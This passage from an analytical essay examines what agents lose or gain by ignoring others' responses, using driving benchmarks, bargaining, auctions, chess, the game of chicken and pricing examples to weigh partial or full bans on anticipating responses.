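All these losses also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. Most of the tests use drivers that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the car in front. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a benchmark that replaces them with drivers that learned from data and respond more like people. With these drivers, the score of the planner that assumes constant speeds dropped from 75.19 to 67.33 on hard scenarios, but only from 91.64 to 90.62 on randomly chosen ones. The comparison does not show how much of the drop came from ignoring responses, but it suggests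 that simple simulations may understate the loss where drivers interact most.

Responses can matter in training as well. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that a vehicle's software had fewer collisions when it was trained among simulated drivers that reacted to it than when it was trained without such feedback. The reduction was up to 27 per cent on one dataset and 79.5 per cent in denser traffic. The software would lose this benefit under a ban that also kept other drivers' reactions out of training.

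### Bargaining, auctions and board games

An agent that ignores responses in bargaining can end up with nothing. Suppose an agent proposes how to split 10 units of money, and the other party will refuse any offer below 3. An agent that anticipates this offers 3 and keeps 7. An LCDT agent whose prior treats each of its own possible whole-number offers from 0 to 10 as equally likely expects acceptance with probability 8/11, whatever it actually offers. It therefore offers 0, and the other party refuses.

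In a sealed-bid auction, an agent loses nothing by treating the other bids as fixed, because nobody can respond to its bid before the auction ends. It may still need to forecast those bids. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the agent doesn't need a forecast, because bidding what the item is worth to it is best whatever the others do. When the same bidders meet every week, however, an agent's bid one week may affect how the others bid the next.

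Chess is closer to bargaining. The quality of almost every move depends on the opponent's possible replies, so a chess program has to consider them. A player that treated its opponent's next move as fixed would be willing to capture a defended pawn with its queen, unless it already expected a move that recaptured the queen. It would also see no difference between a real threat and one the opponent could easily block.

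### Winning a game of chicken

Ignoring responses can also be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a dispute can gain by giving up some of its own options. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its rival's second.

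| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the rival threatens to go straight if the agent does, and promises to swerve if the agent swerves. An agent that believes this compares 0 with 3 and swerves. Now suppose the agent ignores responses and has a fixed forecast that the rival will swerve. It compares 4 with 3 and goes straight. A rival that knows how the agent chooses gains nothing by making the threat. It gets 0 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so it swerves, and the agent gets 4.

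The agent wins because of its forecast as much as its indifference to threats. If it expects the rival to go straight, it swerves and gets 1. A rival could force this by visibly removing its own steering wheel, because the agent ignores responses but still has to forecast what the rival will do. The agent is therefore immune to threats that depend on its choice, but not to unconditional commitments. Two such agents that each expect the other to swerve will crash. The overconfident planners in Mustafa and colleagues' ramp test made a similar error, though by modelling responses badly.

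### Exploitation and lost cooperation

Whether others can exploit an agent that ignores responses depends on the kind of competition. In the two-seller example, the follower software ignores responses but earns more than the seller that anticipates it, because that seller raises its price and the follower can undercut it.

The result reverses if the sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If both ignore responses, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm commits to its output first, knowing that the other will choose the best response. It produces 6 units, the other cuts its output to 3, and the price falls to 3. The firm that anticipated the response earns 18 and the other earns 9.

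Ignoring responses also makes it harder to benefit from reciprocity. Suppose two companies can warn each other about security flaws every month for ten months. Each warning lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. One company sends a warning in the first month and then copies whatever its partner did the month before. A partner that ignores responses never sends a warning, because it considers only the immediate loss. It gains 3 in the first month and nothing afterwards. A partner that anticipates the response sends a warning in each of the first nine months and gains 21 in total.

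The same mechanism keeps both sellers' prices at 6. Breaking it helps customers in the pricing case but leaves both companies less secure here. A ban that covered every repeated relationship would therefore prevent useful cooperation as well as tacit collusion.

### Partial bans

A designer can limit the ban to particular agents. A pricing program could ignore its rivals' responses but still anticipate those of its customers, its suppliers and the competition regulator. Designers sometimes restrict anticipation in this way to make the planning problem smaller. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each self-driving car accounts for its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. This does not protect the driver whom the car is trying to influence.

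A ban can also apply to only some decisions. The *INTERACT* planner predicts how traffic will respond to each of five broad manoeuvres, such as an early merge. It then adjusts the details of each manoeuvre while holding the predicted response fixed. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues penalise adjustments that stray too far from the original manoeuvre. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points on the hard benchmark and 6.7 points in the lane-change scenarios. Ignoring responses therefore worked for small changes to a plan but became riskier as the changes grew.

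Banning only certain channels of influence would preserve more of its benefits. A car might be allowed to count on other drivers making room when it signals, but not on their braking when it cuts in front of them. Path-specific objectives could express this rule by giving the car credit only for responses to the signal. But drivers see the signal and the car's movement together, so the designer would need a model that separates their effects. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory are making cars more aggressive. It adds a formal notion of courtesy to the car's planning while still letting the car anticipate responses.

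An agent loses least from a partial ban when it can forecast others' behavior well and they have little reason to change course because of what it does, as when driving in light traffic or bidding in a one-off sealed auction. It can still merge in dense traffic under a ban, but merging will take longer. Negotiating, teaching and asking for help don't work if the agent must ignore how the other person will respond, though they could work if it had to ignore only bystanders' responses.

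### Adopting the ban alone

Whether a firm is willing to adopt a ban on its own depends partly on whether it would fall behind its competitors. If one of the two sellers charging 6 starts to ignore responses and sets off a lasting price war, both earn less, so the adopter's owner has a reason to refuse even though the firm hasn't fallen behind its rival. In the market where firms choose quantities, the adopter could end up with half its rival's profit.

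Sadigh writes in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the self-driving car industry usually overlooks cars' influence on people and commonly treats people as external disturbances, like moving obstacles. Simulations suggest that cars lose little by this on most roads. A company that wants to operate in crowded city centres has more to lose, because its passengers may choose a competitor whose cars spend less time waiting to merge.

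A broad ban would hurt the developer of a general AI assistant more, because much of the assistant's work consists of asking questions, explaining things and persuading people to check its answers, and customers would notice immediately if it stopped. A ban that covered only rival firms' responses would leave that work intact and mainly affect customers who wanted help with pricing or negotiation. Those customers could go to another developer for that help, so a regulator that wanted the ban to affect markets would have to impose it on every developer or on the firms that use the software.
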